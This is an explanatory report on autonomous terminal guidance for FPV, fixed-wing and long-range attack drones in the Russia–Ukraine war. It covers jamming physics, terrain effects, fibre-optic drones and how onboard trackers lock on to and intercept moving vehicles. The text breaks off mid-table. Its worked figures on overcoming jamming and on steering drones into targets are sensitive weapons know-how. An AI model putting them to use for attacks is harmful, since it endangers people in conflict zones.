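# Drones That Finish Their Attack After Jamming: Autonomous Terminal Guidance in the Russia–Ukraine War

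## The drones, their radio links and the last stretch of an attack

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small drones have become the main weapon of the front line. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties to them. A person steers most of these drones by radio, so each army tries to jam the other's signals with radio noise. Jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds before a drone reaches its target. Terminal guidance addresses this by having onboard software steer the drone from some hundreds of metres out to impact, so that the attack continues after the operator loses contact.

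### The drones

The smallest and most numerous kind is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a quadcopter that its operator flies through its forward camera, usually only once, because it explodes on the target. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that these drones measure seven to twelve inches a side, carry a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms and cost about $500 per sortie. His team's operators often sat as far as ten kilometres from the target.

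FPV drones have grown larger since early in the war. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, seven-inch propellers were the most common in 2022, but nine- to ten-inch models later overtook them because they carry more and fly further. In April 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced tests of a new generation from eight makers. The ministry said these drones flew up to 25 kilometres and hit targets under several types of jamming, according to LB.ua's news report *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026).

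Fixed-wing attack drones resemble model aeroplanes. They are less agile than quadcopters but fly farther, reaching artillery, supply roads and towns some tens of kilometres behind the front. Russia's best known are the Molniya, which is cheap and crude, and the Lancet. Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 of these two types in the week from 29 October to 4 November 2026 and claimed to have stopped 7,225 of them, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*.

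Long-range one-way drones fly hundreds of kilometres, sometimes more than a thousand, to cities, refineries and airfields. Russia mostly uses Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones, which it calls Geran. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 Shaheds and accompanying decoys, nearly 60 per cent of them jet-powered, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine builds its own long-range drones. Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes soldiers beside a field unloading one that looked like a miniature jet from a truck. An operator of another Ukrainian model told CSIS that before each mission he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages, for a target that may be over 1,250 kilometres away.

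These kinds of drone have begun to overlap. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the front daily, reports that Russian forces now fit some Shaheds with cameras and radio control and use them to chase moving vehicles close behind the Ukrainian lines, a task previously done by smaller drones.

### An FPV attack from request to impact

An ordinary FPV attack starts when a commander asks a crew to hit a target that a reconnaissance drone has found, such as a truck under some trees. In the best conditions, Jajcay's team needed about fifteen minutes from the request to the impact. He estimates that a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The team sometimes waited up to half an hour for a free frequency, because a dozen crews might be sharing a handful of them.

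Two radio links connect the drone in flight to its operator. The control link carries his commands to the drone, and the video link carries the camera picture back to his goggles. He needs both at every moment because FPV drones, which derive from racing and stunt drones, can hardly hover or fly slowly. If the control link fails, the drone stops responding to his commands, and if only the video link fails, he can still steer but cannot see where the drone is going.

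The video link is weaker than the control link. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, visited a Ukrainian military workshop in January 2026 and found that the control links in use there had held up well, while video remained an acute problem for both armies. The drone sends its picture across a wide band at fairly high power, so a jammer can easily find the signal and fill the pilot's goggles with static. One engineer told him that the Russians try to block the pilot's view rather than take control of the drone.

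Schwennesen writes that the difference between a video delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can also decide an attack, which is one reason front-line crews still use analogue video. CSIS gives a delay of two to three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers less than two metres in 100 milliseconds but 33 to 50 metres in two to three seconds, and nobody could fly an unstable quadcopter into a moving vehicle with the longer delay. The CSIS figure presumably describes relayed or long-distance links, though the study does not limit it to them.

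Satellite navigation, the third signal that jammers attack, has almost no role in these FPV attacks. Jajcay's drones had no satellite receiver or compass. The operator knew the landscape, and a navigator beside him, who could usually see the video from both the FPV drone and the reconnaissance drone, told him where to go. A Shahed relies more on satellite navigation because it has to find a place hundreds of kilometres away, often with nobody looking through a camera, and losing the satellite signals can send it off course.

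In the terminal phase, the last stretch of the flight, the drone drops towards the truck, trees and houses come between it and the operator, and it may enter the range of a jammer protecting the target. Contact therefore tends to fail just when steering must be most precise. According to Jajcay, a pilot without technical help climbs, points the drone at the target and hopes that momentum will carry it in after the signal is lost. Jajcay says this method loses a good deal of precision against a doorway or cellar entrance.

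With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself to the target instead. The operator marks the target while he still has a picture. This step, called lock-on, gives the onboard software one object to follow, and from then on the drone needs neither link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one recorded attack. The display shows several lost-signal warnings early in the flight. At 56 seconds a menu appears for the operator to confirm a target. By 62 seconds the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies the rest of the way with no further input.

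### What "autonomous" can mean

News reports and official statements use the word "autonomous" for at least three different abilities. CSIS found no legal or policy definition of the term in Ukraine, and heard Ukrainian officials apply it to almost any unmanned system with some automatic function.

The simplest ability is holding a course without satellite navigation. An onboard computer compares the camera's view of the ground with stored maps and satellite images, and corrects the drone's position. The drone doesn't need to recognise a target to do this. Irina Terekh, who runs the drone maker Fire Point, told the Ukrainian agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company uses this comparison for the final course correction, and that a person should still make the final decision. CSIS describes a Ukrainian long-range drone that flies parts of its route by itself, while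 an operator steers most of the final approach. That model is reportedly behind up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries.

When a drone finishes an attack on an operator-chosen target, a person has seen and marked a specific object, and the drone completes the approach. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military calls this "last-mile" navigation and uses the term only for the stage after the operator has confirmed the target. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* similarly describes a weapon that fixes on a target during its final approach and completes the attack without more human intervention. The operator has chosen the target but may be unable to call off the attack once the radio links are lost.

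A drone that chooses its own target selects from the types of object its software has learned to recognise. One expert consulted by UNN describes a drone that stores images of tanks, armoured vehicles and special transport, and can match them against its camera picture while nobody is in contact with it. Varenikova reports that many systems in development can pick out vehicles unaided and that some can pick out people; SkyFall, a large Ukrainian drone maker, is quietly testing the recognition of people. Only drones that can choose their own targets meet the American military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which CSIS quotes as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

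The same equipment, running the same recognition software, can fall on either side of that line. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit, about the size of a bar of soap, whose software detects infantry, cars, vans, trucks and tanks and locks on from a kilometre away. If the software draws a box around a truck and a pilot confirms it, the truck is an operator-chosen target. If the software draws the box after the pilot has lost the video feed and attacks without confirmation, the truck is a machine-chosen target.

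Published descriptions often leave unclear whether the pilot pointed out the target before the drone took over. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced a test in which drones had to "detect and acquire" a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and then strike it in "fully autonomous mode", with the pilot's hands off the controls. The announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, adds that a human still decides to carry out a strike, but leaves unclear whether the pilot had pointed out the vehicle first. A glossary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covers both flight after a lost signal and target recognition in a single sentence under "AI integration".

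### A short chronology

- 2022 to mid-2023: operators fly FPV drones by hand all the way to impact, and in early 2023 Ukrainian brigades form their first drone assault companies, according to OSW.
- Mid to late 2023: Russia begins to use machine vision, software that memorises and follows the image of a target, on the Lancet-3, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).
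- 2024: jamming reaches a mass scale, and estimates that OSW cites have it stopping up to 75 per cent of all drones on both sides.
- March 2024: Ukraine demonstrates drones with machine vision of its own, and during the year its forces begin to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million that the country built.
- May 2025: first reports describe a Russian drone at the front that selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike.
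- 2026: the Ukrainian ministry reports more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems in use against enemy targets, and ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year.
- December 2026: the American analyst Rob Lee says that Russia is using AI-equipped Molniya drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia, with many recognition errors, as UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* relays from the BBC.

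The date when lock-on became common is less certain than such a list suggests. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using drones with these abilities at scale, and that October OSW still thought the technology needed more work before wide deployment. The tenfold rise in 2026 is reported only by the ministry, which published no starting figure, so the rise could be from hundreds of strikes to thousands or something much larger.

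### Who supplies the figures

Nearly everybody who publishes a number on these drones has something to gain from it. The Ukrainian ministry has to justify a very large programme. OSW puts the 2025 budget for domestically produced drones at 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion), before a further increase that summer. Makers benefit from good results because the ministry bases its purchases on them. It told LB.ua in April 2026 that 80 per cent of its resources would go to designs that battlefield data had shown to be effective, and the September test ended with procurement recommendations for six of the seven makers that took part.

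Units earn electronic points for strikes verified on video and exchange them for new drones and other equipment through a state marketplace. The ministry logged more than 819,000 such strikes in 2025, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*, a Norwegian report on its figures. Video proof makes strikes harder to invent, but it doesn't make units record their misses as carefully.

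OSW puts the Ukrainian industry's net profit in 2024 at more than 13.8 billion hryvnias, three times the previous year's, and wartime secrecy hides most of the procurement system from view. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the guidance firm The Fourth Law, told UNITED24 Media that his module makes strikes two to four times as effective for ten per cent more money. The claim may be true, but he sells the module, so it needs independent verification.

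Journalists and analysts have less financial stake in the drones but often draw on the same people. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) credits its account of the September test to the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, so the two publications count as one source. CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. Schwennesen saw the workshop as a guest of the unit that runs it. Jajcay is unusually useful because he had no drone to sell and kept his own statistics. However, those statistics cover one team over six months, and he uses them to argue that NATO armies should fund mortars first.

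Figures also change meaning when sources repeat them. OSW expected Ukraine to build more than 4.5 million drones of all types in 2025, including just over two million FPV drones. The Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million as the number of FPV drones alone. It also describes the growth from about 5,000 drones in 2022 as 900 per cent, but by its own numbers the increase was 900-fold.

Less information is available about the Russian side, and most of it is second-hand. Western analysts rely on Russian developers' product announcements, selectively released combat footage, and Ukrainian specialists who examine what lands on their side. For instance, the Institute for the Study of War's account of the Russian drone that selects its own targets starts from a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert's observations.

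## How jamming and terrain cut a drone off, and the other ways round it

A radio receiver can follow a signal only while that signal stands out from everything else arriving on the same frequency. A jammer adds noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal, without having to break a code or damage the drone. Whether this works depends mostly on the drone's distance from the operator and from the jammer.

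### The jammer-to-signal ratio

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so in open air their strength falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, a receiver picks up a quarter of the power. Engineers compare the two signals through the jammer-to-signal ratio: the jamming power that reaches the receiver, divided by the power of the wanted signal there. If the antennas are equal, this works out as

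ratio = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose an operator has a one-watt transmitter 10 kilometres from the drone, and a ten-watt jammer stands 500 metres from the drone. The jammer is ten times as powerful and 20 times closer. Signal power falls with the square of distance, so the jammer's noise reaches the drone 4,000 times (10 × 20²) stronger than the operator's commands. The operator would need a four-kilowatt transmitter to match the jammer.

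The ratio climbs steeply towards the end of the flight. The table is for the same equipment, with the jammer beside the target and the operator, drone and target in a straight line 10.5 kilometres long.

| Drone's distance from the target | Drone's distance from the operator | Jammer-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 5.5 km | about 12 |
| 2 km | 8.5 km | about 180 |
| 1 km | 9.5 km | about 900 |
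| 500 m | 10 km | 4,000 |
| 100 m | 10.4 km | about 108,000 |

These numbers only illustrate the principle. On the simple formula, the jammer's signal would match the operator's when the drone still had eight kilometres to fly. Real drones often get much closer, partly because a jammer rarely puts all its power on the drone's channel. If it spreads its ten watts over a band 100 times as wide, the ratio of jamming to signal at 500 metres drops from 4,000 to 40.

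Obstacles change the figures too. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) models a signal that can fade faster than the square of the distance, and adds a random term for terrain, obstacles and weather. If both signals faded with the cube of the distance, the 4,000 in the example would become 80,000.

A jammer's range depends heavily on how well it matches the radio it attacks. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, describes spot jammers, which put noise on a single frequency, and sweep jammers, which jump from one frequency to the next and let some data through. It also reports an experiment in which Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec built a jammer to match the signal formats of two ordinary remote-control systems. At the same power, their jammer worked at 2.4 times the distance of a sweep jammer against one system and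 5.7 times against the other. In open air, a sweep jammer would need about six times the power to reach as far against the first system and 32 times against the second.

Pilots have also had to move back, which weakens their signal relative to the jamming. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), a field report from the London defence institute RUSI, describes Russian forces systematically hunting Ukrainian drone crews to push them away from the front. When a pilot moves from five to ten kilometres from the target area, his signal there loses three quarters of its strength, while the jamming stays as strong as before.

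### Why control and video fail separately

To cut the control link, a jammer has to drown out the signal at the drone, where the receiver is. The drone also sends video back to a receiver with the operator. A jammer beside the target may overwhelm the drone's receiver but barely affect the operator's, which is more than ten kilometres away and perhaps behind a hill.

In the worked example, if the drone also sends its video at one watt, the ratio at the operator's receiver is only about nine when the drone is 500 metres from the target. That can still ruin an analogue picture if the noise has a clear path to the receiver. Aiming the receiver's antenna at the drone doesn't help much, because the jammer beside the target lies in the same direction. To cut off pilots' video reliably, an army needs jammers closer to the pilots, or higher up, than the ones that protect a single truck.

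*SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, reports a test in which jamming only the video channel stopped an operator from manoeuvring a drone he could not see directly.

Another weakness of analogue video is that the enemy can watch it. The drones Jajcay flew sent unencrypted pictures, and according to RUSI, intercepting such video and tracking radio signals help units coordinate their defences. A vehicle crew that sees itself in the picture knows it is the target and has a few seconds to switch on its jammer.

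### Losing the signal near the ground

A drone can lose contact without being jammed. The radio frequencies that FPV drones use work best with a clear line of sight, so the length of the stretch flown without contact depends on how tall the obstacles are and how close they stand to the target.

Suppose the operator's antenna is on a ten-metre mast ten kilometres away, the ground is flat, and a row of trees 15 metres tall grows 100 metres in front of the target. The drone drops out of the antenna's direct view about 15 metres above the target. If it dives at 30 degrees and 60 kilometres an hour, it flies its last 30 metres without a clear link, which takes nearly two seconds. If the obstacle were instead a 50-metre ridge one kilometre short of the target, the drone would fly about 110 metres without a clear link, which would take more than six seconds. A truck at the same speed would cover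 over 100 metres in that time.

Some radio energy still gets round obstacles by bouncing off the ground and walls. These reflections arrive slightly out of step and can cancel one another. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) describes how the resulting "deep fades" break the connection. The picture may return a few metres further on, but a diving drone has little distance left before impact.

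Terrain can also make jamming more effective. A hill that blocks the operator's signal doesn't block a jammer on the target's side, so the ratio of jamming to signal can jump within a second. Pilots therefore often can't tell whether they lost a drone to terrain or to jamming. Jajcay's team sometimes could not attack because the target was on the wrong side of a building or hill.

### How many drones jamming stops

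Jajcay's team flew drones in Donbas in 2024 and 2025. By his count, enemy jamming ended 31 per cent of its sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about three per cent, and interference from other drones at least another three per cent. Together, these radio problems ended roughly 37 per cent.

The 31 per cent probably understates the effect of jamming, because it leaves out the drones that never took off. When Ukrainian units announced their own jamming, the team did not fly, sometimes for hours. But commanders also sometimes ordered flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the figure. Jajcay concluded that FPV operations became effectively impossible wherever jammers were available and running.

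Higher figures measure different things. A Russian counter-drone unit told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones around Bakhmut never reached their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit's job was to stop those drones, and it attributed the failures to distance and terrain as well as jamming. The 75 per cent that OSW cites covers all drones, not only FPV drones.

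RUSI's 2025 report states that electronic warfare, the military's term for jamming and listening to signals, can effectively close an area to radio-controlled FPV drones. It also describes a shift in jamming equipment from a few large vehicles to many small antennas and power units, which crews can replace quickly and run from a generator or the grid. Forces News reports that RUSI researcher Justin Bronk finds dedicated anti-drone jammers at all levels of Russia's ground forces.

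These findings come from visits and interviews. For *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Watling and Reynolds (2025) toured several Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025. They describe the result as a series of field notes to be read alongside other work. It seems right to read RUSI's later report the same way, because its sample favours unusually successful units.

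Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports another RUSI study, which found that about ten drones usually get through in salvos of 100 to 150 long-range drones against well-defended sites. Air defences cause most of those losses, so the figure is not a measure of jamming. The study's figures for GMLRS, American rockets that steer partly by satellite, show the effect of jamming better. Ukrainian military data put their hit rate at nearly 70 per cent in 2022, around 30 per cent in 2023–24 and often about eight per cent in 2025, though interception also explains part of that fall.

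No army can leave its jammers on all the time, because they also block its own radios and drones. RUSI found that Ukrainian units sometimes had to coordinate jamming down to platoon level, because the jammers on a platoon's vehicles could cut off its own communications. Operations failed when units didn't coordinate. Jajcay saw infantry switch on portable jammers whenever they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Jamming is therefore heaviest in short bursts and around things worth protecting, so an attacking drone meets most of it just before impact.

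### Changing frequencies, relays and satellites

The cheapest response is to change frequency. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels in a pattern the enemy doesn't know, so a jammer must guess the next channel or spread its power over all of them. Jajcay found that hopping was still rare on FPV drones in 2025, and that most used simple analogue radios, partly to save money. Hopping is also harder for video than for control signals, because video takes up much more of the band.

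Some jammers try to learn the order in which a transmitter switches channels. Grekhov and colleagues at the Kyiv Aviation Institute simulated one that tracks which channel tends to follow which and jams the most likely next one. Their transmitter, trained by trial and error, learned to choose among its 16 channels almost evenly and at random, which left the jammer no pattern to exploit. Adding a little error correction then considerably reduced data loss.

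The simulation used jammer-to-signal ratios of 0.5 to 1.2, far below the 4,000 in the earlier example. In that example, a jammer could split its power across all 16 channels and still be 250 times stronger than the operator on each one. Hopping helps most when a drone is some way from the jammer, and much less in the last few hundred metres.

A relay is a second drone that hovers between the operator and the attack drone and passes signals on. Its height gives it a line of sight over trees and ridges, and its position shortens the final leg of the operator's signal. With a one-watt relay one kilometre from the drone, the ratio in the worked example falls from 4,000 to 40. CSIS notes that Ukrainian crews can turn an ordinary FPV frame into a relay by changing what it carries, and RUSI saw reconnaissance and bomber drones used as relays too.

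The relay, however, needs its own frequencies in an already crowded band and gives the enemy another transmitter to find. RUSI reports that reconnaissance teams can't move away quickly once their signals reveal them, because their equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes.

A drone with a satellite terminal doesn't need a radio link along the ground. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee describes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, as fast, fairly cheap and almost impossible to jam. The terminal's beam points up at the satellite, so a jammer on the ground has trouble getting a signal into it.

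A drone flown over a satellite link depends on whoever runs the network. Russian forces lost nearly all their access to Starlink, which Lee calls game-changing. Delay also matters. RUSI reports that soldiers can drive ground robots from the brigade's rear because a two-second lag does little harm at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, but that an FPV pilot would probably crash with the same lag. A satellite link may be much quicker than that, but the terminal adds weight and expense to a small, disposable quadcopter.

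Armies can also attack the jammers. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian strikes on Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment rose by 300 per cent in March and April 2026, with nearly 80 systems targeted. RUSI found that drones often lack the explosive power to destroy a well-protected jamming post, and Ukrainian officers prefer laser-guided artillery shells for such posts. These shells are immune to radio jamming, but someone has to mark the target with a laser.

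### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone is connected to its pilot by a glass thread that looks like fishing line. The thread carries commands to the drone and high-resolution video back as pulses of light, according to Forces News. Radio jamming does not affect the light, and hills between the drone and its pilot do not block it. The drone also emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect.

Russia began using fiber-optic drones in 2024, and they played a large part in its recapture of most of the territory that Ukraine had taken in the Kursk region. Their batteries last longer because they have no video transmitter to drain them. Jajcay mentions drones that land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. By early 2026 this had become a regular Russian tactic around Kostyantynivka, according to Ukrainian military sources cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to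 Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Pilots wake these "sleeper" drones when a target comes near.

The length of the cable limits the drone's range. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* puts the range at about ten kilometres, and more for newer models. The Ukrainian maker Ptashka has shown an FPV drone that it says carries a 50-kilometre spool. The drone has to lift the whole spool at take-off, so a longer cable leaves less capacity for explosives or battery.

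The thread also makes the drone harder to fly. It can catch on branches or buildings, and Jajcay explains that a pilot can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Several operators he knew resisted using the drones. Other drones can cut the thread as they cross it, a Ukrainian ground-robot commander told Euromaidan Press in *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). The article adds that most systems now carry a backup radio for that reason. Once the thread breaks, however, the drone is exposed to jammers again.

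The enemy can also find and hit the pilots of fibre-optic drones, according to RUSI. CEPA reports that a Ukrainian unit once followed cables back to a Russian drone base and struck it.

The price of cable has risen sharply. In 2025, Jajcay estimated that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model. A year later, the Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a simple radio FPV drone could cost as little as $350. Both armies import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, so a price rise there does more harm to the side that relies on cable more, which in 2026 was Russia.

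### Did fibre beat onboard guidance?

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the company A19Lab and once chaired Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press in *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that Ukrainian industry concentrated on last-mile targeting while Russia attached fibre-optic cables to its drones and scaled up. In his view, fibre proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

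Soldiers quoted in the same article largely support him. A pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade calls the guidance unfinished and poor at following vehicles over rough ground, and many operators prefer fibre. Interest in guidance also collapsed between March and June 2024. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the guidance company Twist Robotics, blames a firm that put units off guidance by selling cheap kits without training. He has his own product to defend, but his account would explain the poor early results.

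RUSI heard a similar complaint in 2025 about "pixel lock", a common name for guidance that follows an object locked in the picture. An experienced commander said his pilots would never use it while they still had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. The exceptions were air-defence systems, drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines.

David Axe, an American journalist who covers the war, accepts Jajcay's account for its time but argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. According to Axe, FPV drones received it on a large scale from 2025, and fixed-wing drones that strike supply roads far behind the front followed in 2026. Successful attacks on convoys show that guidance works often enough to matter, but not how many drones missed.

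Much of this disagreement arises because the sources compare autonomous guidance with different alternatives. The commander in RUSI's report judged it worse than a pilot who still had a video feed. Axe compares it with a drone that nobody is steering because the link has failed. Goncharuk's comparison is the most direct, because both methods are meant to survive jamming, but he was judging short-range drones and the software of 2024 and 2025.

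Range and price have since changed how fibre-optic cable compares with autonomous guidance. No cable reaches the roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front where Ukrainian drones were hunting lorries in May 2026. Brave1's head of AI said a simple targeting module costs about $150 per drone, a small fraction of what a long spool now costs. The module saves money only if it works, and some units found it more practical to buy another drone than an expensive upgrade.

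For a short flight against a doorway or a vehicle under trees, a fibre-optic cable still has the advantage of letting the operator see the target until impact. The Atlantic Council expects fibre-optic drones to coexist with conventional ones and warns that armies relying on radio alone risk serious disruption at critical moments. In 2026 Russia was still using fibre and radio FPV drones together against the supply roads around Kostyantynivka.

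## How a drone locks on to a target and homes in on it

After lock-on, a drone without a cable or a working radio link steers using only its own camera picture. Software called a tracker finds the marked object again in each new frame, and the flight software steers towards the object until the drone hits it. An expert consulted by UNN says Russian and Ukrainian systems work on similar principles and differ mainly in processing speed, memory and components.

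### Marking the target

The operator flies the drone by hand until he can make out a target. VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, helps him identify it by showing an enlarged section of the picture in the corner of his screen. When he activates lock-on, the drone begins its final descent towards the point he selected. While the control link lasts, he can still nudge the drone with one stick, for instance towards a tank's thinnest armour.

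The Fourth Law showed CSIS a similar process, in which a pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of a grainy analogue picture and flipped a switch. A red square then framed the truck as the software took over. Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* describes a test of the same company's drones in a field outside Kyiv. A drone locked on to a white Lada from 100 metres above, dived at it and broke off two metres short of it.

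The target can also be a building. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, includes a report about a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa, who attacked a building with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Jamming had already defeated earlier drones. One of the Bumblebee's two cameras focused on the building's eastern side, and a colleague compared the image with a digital map and agreed that this was the target. Lipa then flipped a switch and the drone dived without further human guidance, as it would have done if they had picked the wrong building.

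The tracking software takes its picture straight from the camera, so static in the pilot's goggles doesn't affect it. But the pilot has to mark the target in the transmitted picture, which may be degraded.

### Following it from frame to frame

At lock-on, the tracker stores a small patch of the picture that contains the marked object. When the next frame arrives, it searches around the same place for the area most like the stored patch and moves its box there. At 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers just over half a metre between frames, so the object barely moves or grows in the picture. The tracker therefore has to search only a small part of each frame, which a small, cheap computer can manage.

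The stored patch also has to be constantly updated, because a truck that is a smudge at 500 metres fills about a third of the picture's width at 10 metres. Each update can take in a little background, such as a strip of road or a branch. If enough background builds up, the box slides off the truck and settles on something beside it, which engineers call drift. The Fourth Law's module is designed to prevent this with a separate neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline, while one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone.

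A tracker of this kind works the same way on a tank, a haystack or a shadow, so an operator can mark a doorway or a trench opening even if the software was never trained to recognize one. For the same reason, the tracker cannot detect when the object in its box is no longer a truck.

### From the picture to the steering

The camera is fixed to the drone, so an object's position in the picture shows its direction from the drone. A truck that appears right of centre is to the right of where the drone is pointing. The simplest steering rule is to turn until the object is in the middle of the picture and keep it there. This works well against a parked truck.

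A moving truck is harder to hit. Suppose a drone is flying at 100 km/h, 100 metres from a road, and a truck crosses in front of it at 60 km/h. If the drone flies straight to where the truck is now, it arrives 3.6 seconds later, when the truck has moved 60 metres. If it keeps turning to point at the truck's current position, it flies a curve and approaches the truck from behind, turning more and more sharply for most of the way. If it can't turn that fast, or the software reacts late, it passes behind the truck.

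The drone reaches the truck sooner by aiming ahead of it. In this example, flying straight to a point 75 metres further along the road takes 4.5 seconds, against about 5.6 for the curved chase. The drone can do this without calculating the meeting point. Sailors know that if another ship stays in the same compass direction from their own while getting closer, the two will collide. A drone can use the same rule by turning until the target's direction stops shifting. The truck then stays at one place in the picture, off to the side, and grows. If the truck brakes or turns, its direction starts shifting again and the drone corrects its course.

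The angle of approach also matters. According to CSIS, a pilot has more time to react when chasing a vehicle from behind, has very little when approaching head-on, and must constantly realign when the vehicle crosses from the side. CSIS is describing human pilots, but the geometry is the same for software. At the speeds above, the drone closes the last 100 metres in nine seconds from behind and in just over two seconds head-on.

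CSIS lists predicting a target's manoeuvres among the improvements it expects in future versions, so the systems on sale in early 2025 presumably did little of it. Their makers still claimed that ZIR, the soap-sized recognition kit, could handle targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour, and VGI-9 up to 80. Those figures are plausible for a truck on a straight road. A vehicle crossing rough ground may be harder to hit even at a much lower speed, because it keeps changing direction and drops out of view in dips.

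A drone that reaches its target may still miss the vulnerable part. ZIR's claimed precision is about 90 centimetres, but CSIS found that operators expected guidance to hit within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point. VGI-9 can usually guide a drone into a tank, but it can't guarantee a hit on the vulnerable section, where a strike would destroy the tank.

### What a recogniser adds

A recogniser is software that has learned to find certain types of object anywhere in a picture, without a person pointing to them. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that developers feed the software a very large number of labelled pictures, from which it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. In flight, it draws boxes around likely objects and gives each a label and a score for how well it fits.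 It ignores objects that score below a set threshold. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software does not understand the situation as an operator does.

Recognition software can help the operator before lock-on. The Bumblebee's seller claims, in a pamphlet quoted by DroneXL (2026), that its software highlights soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones before human pilots spot them. According to Glavcom's *Штучний інтелект допомагає ЗСУ нищити ворога*, which draws on the defence ministry, Ukraine's state marketplace lists recognition and terminal guidance as separate types of module among its 46 AI products, so a unit can have one without the other.

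A drone that combines a patch tracker with a recogniser can find a target again after losing sight of it. If a truck drives behind a row of trees for two seconds, a patch tracker alone either loses the lock or starts tracking the leaves. With a recogniser, the software can search the far side of the trees for a truck and resume the attack. The recogniser also helps against drift, because it can detect when the tracking box contains gravel instead of a vehicle.

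The recogniser finds a truck, but it may not be the one the operator marked. If five trucks pass behind trees, the drone may follow a different one when they reappear. The software can narrow the search to the place where the marked truck should reappear, but trucks in a column drive close together. The software can therefore end up selecting the target instead of the operator in the middle of an attack, on roads that civilian vehicles may also be using.

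UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, a trade report that repeats the maker's claims, lists three modes for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module: manual, AI targeting, and AI targeting with a neural network tuned for armoured vehicles. The two AI modes seem to offer a choice between following anything the pilot marks and following armoured vehicles more reliably.

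### How little the camera shows

A lens with a 90-degree field of view takes in a scene twice as wide as the distance to it, or one kilometre wide at 500 metres. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel then covers almost 80 centimetres, so a seven-metre vehicle seen from the side is about nine pixels across. The table gives the same calculation for other distances and for a person half a metre wide.

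| Distance | Width of the scene | Vehicle, 7 m | Person, 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4,000 m | 2 pixels | less than 1 |
| 1 km | 2,000 m | 4 to 5 pixels | less than 1 |
| 500 m | 1,000 m | 9 pixels | less than 1 |
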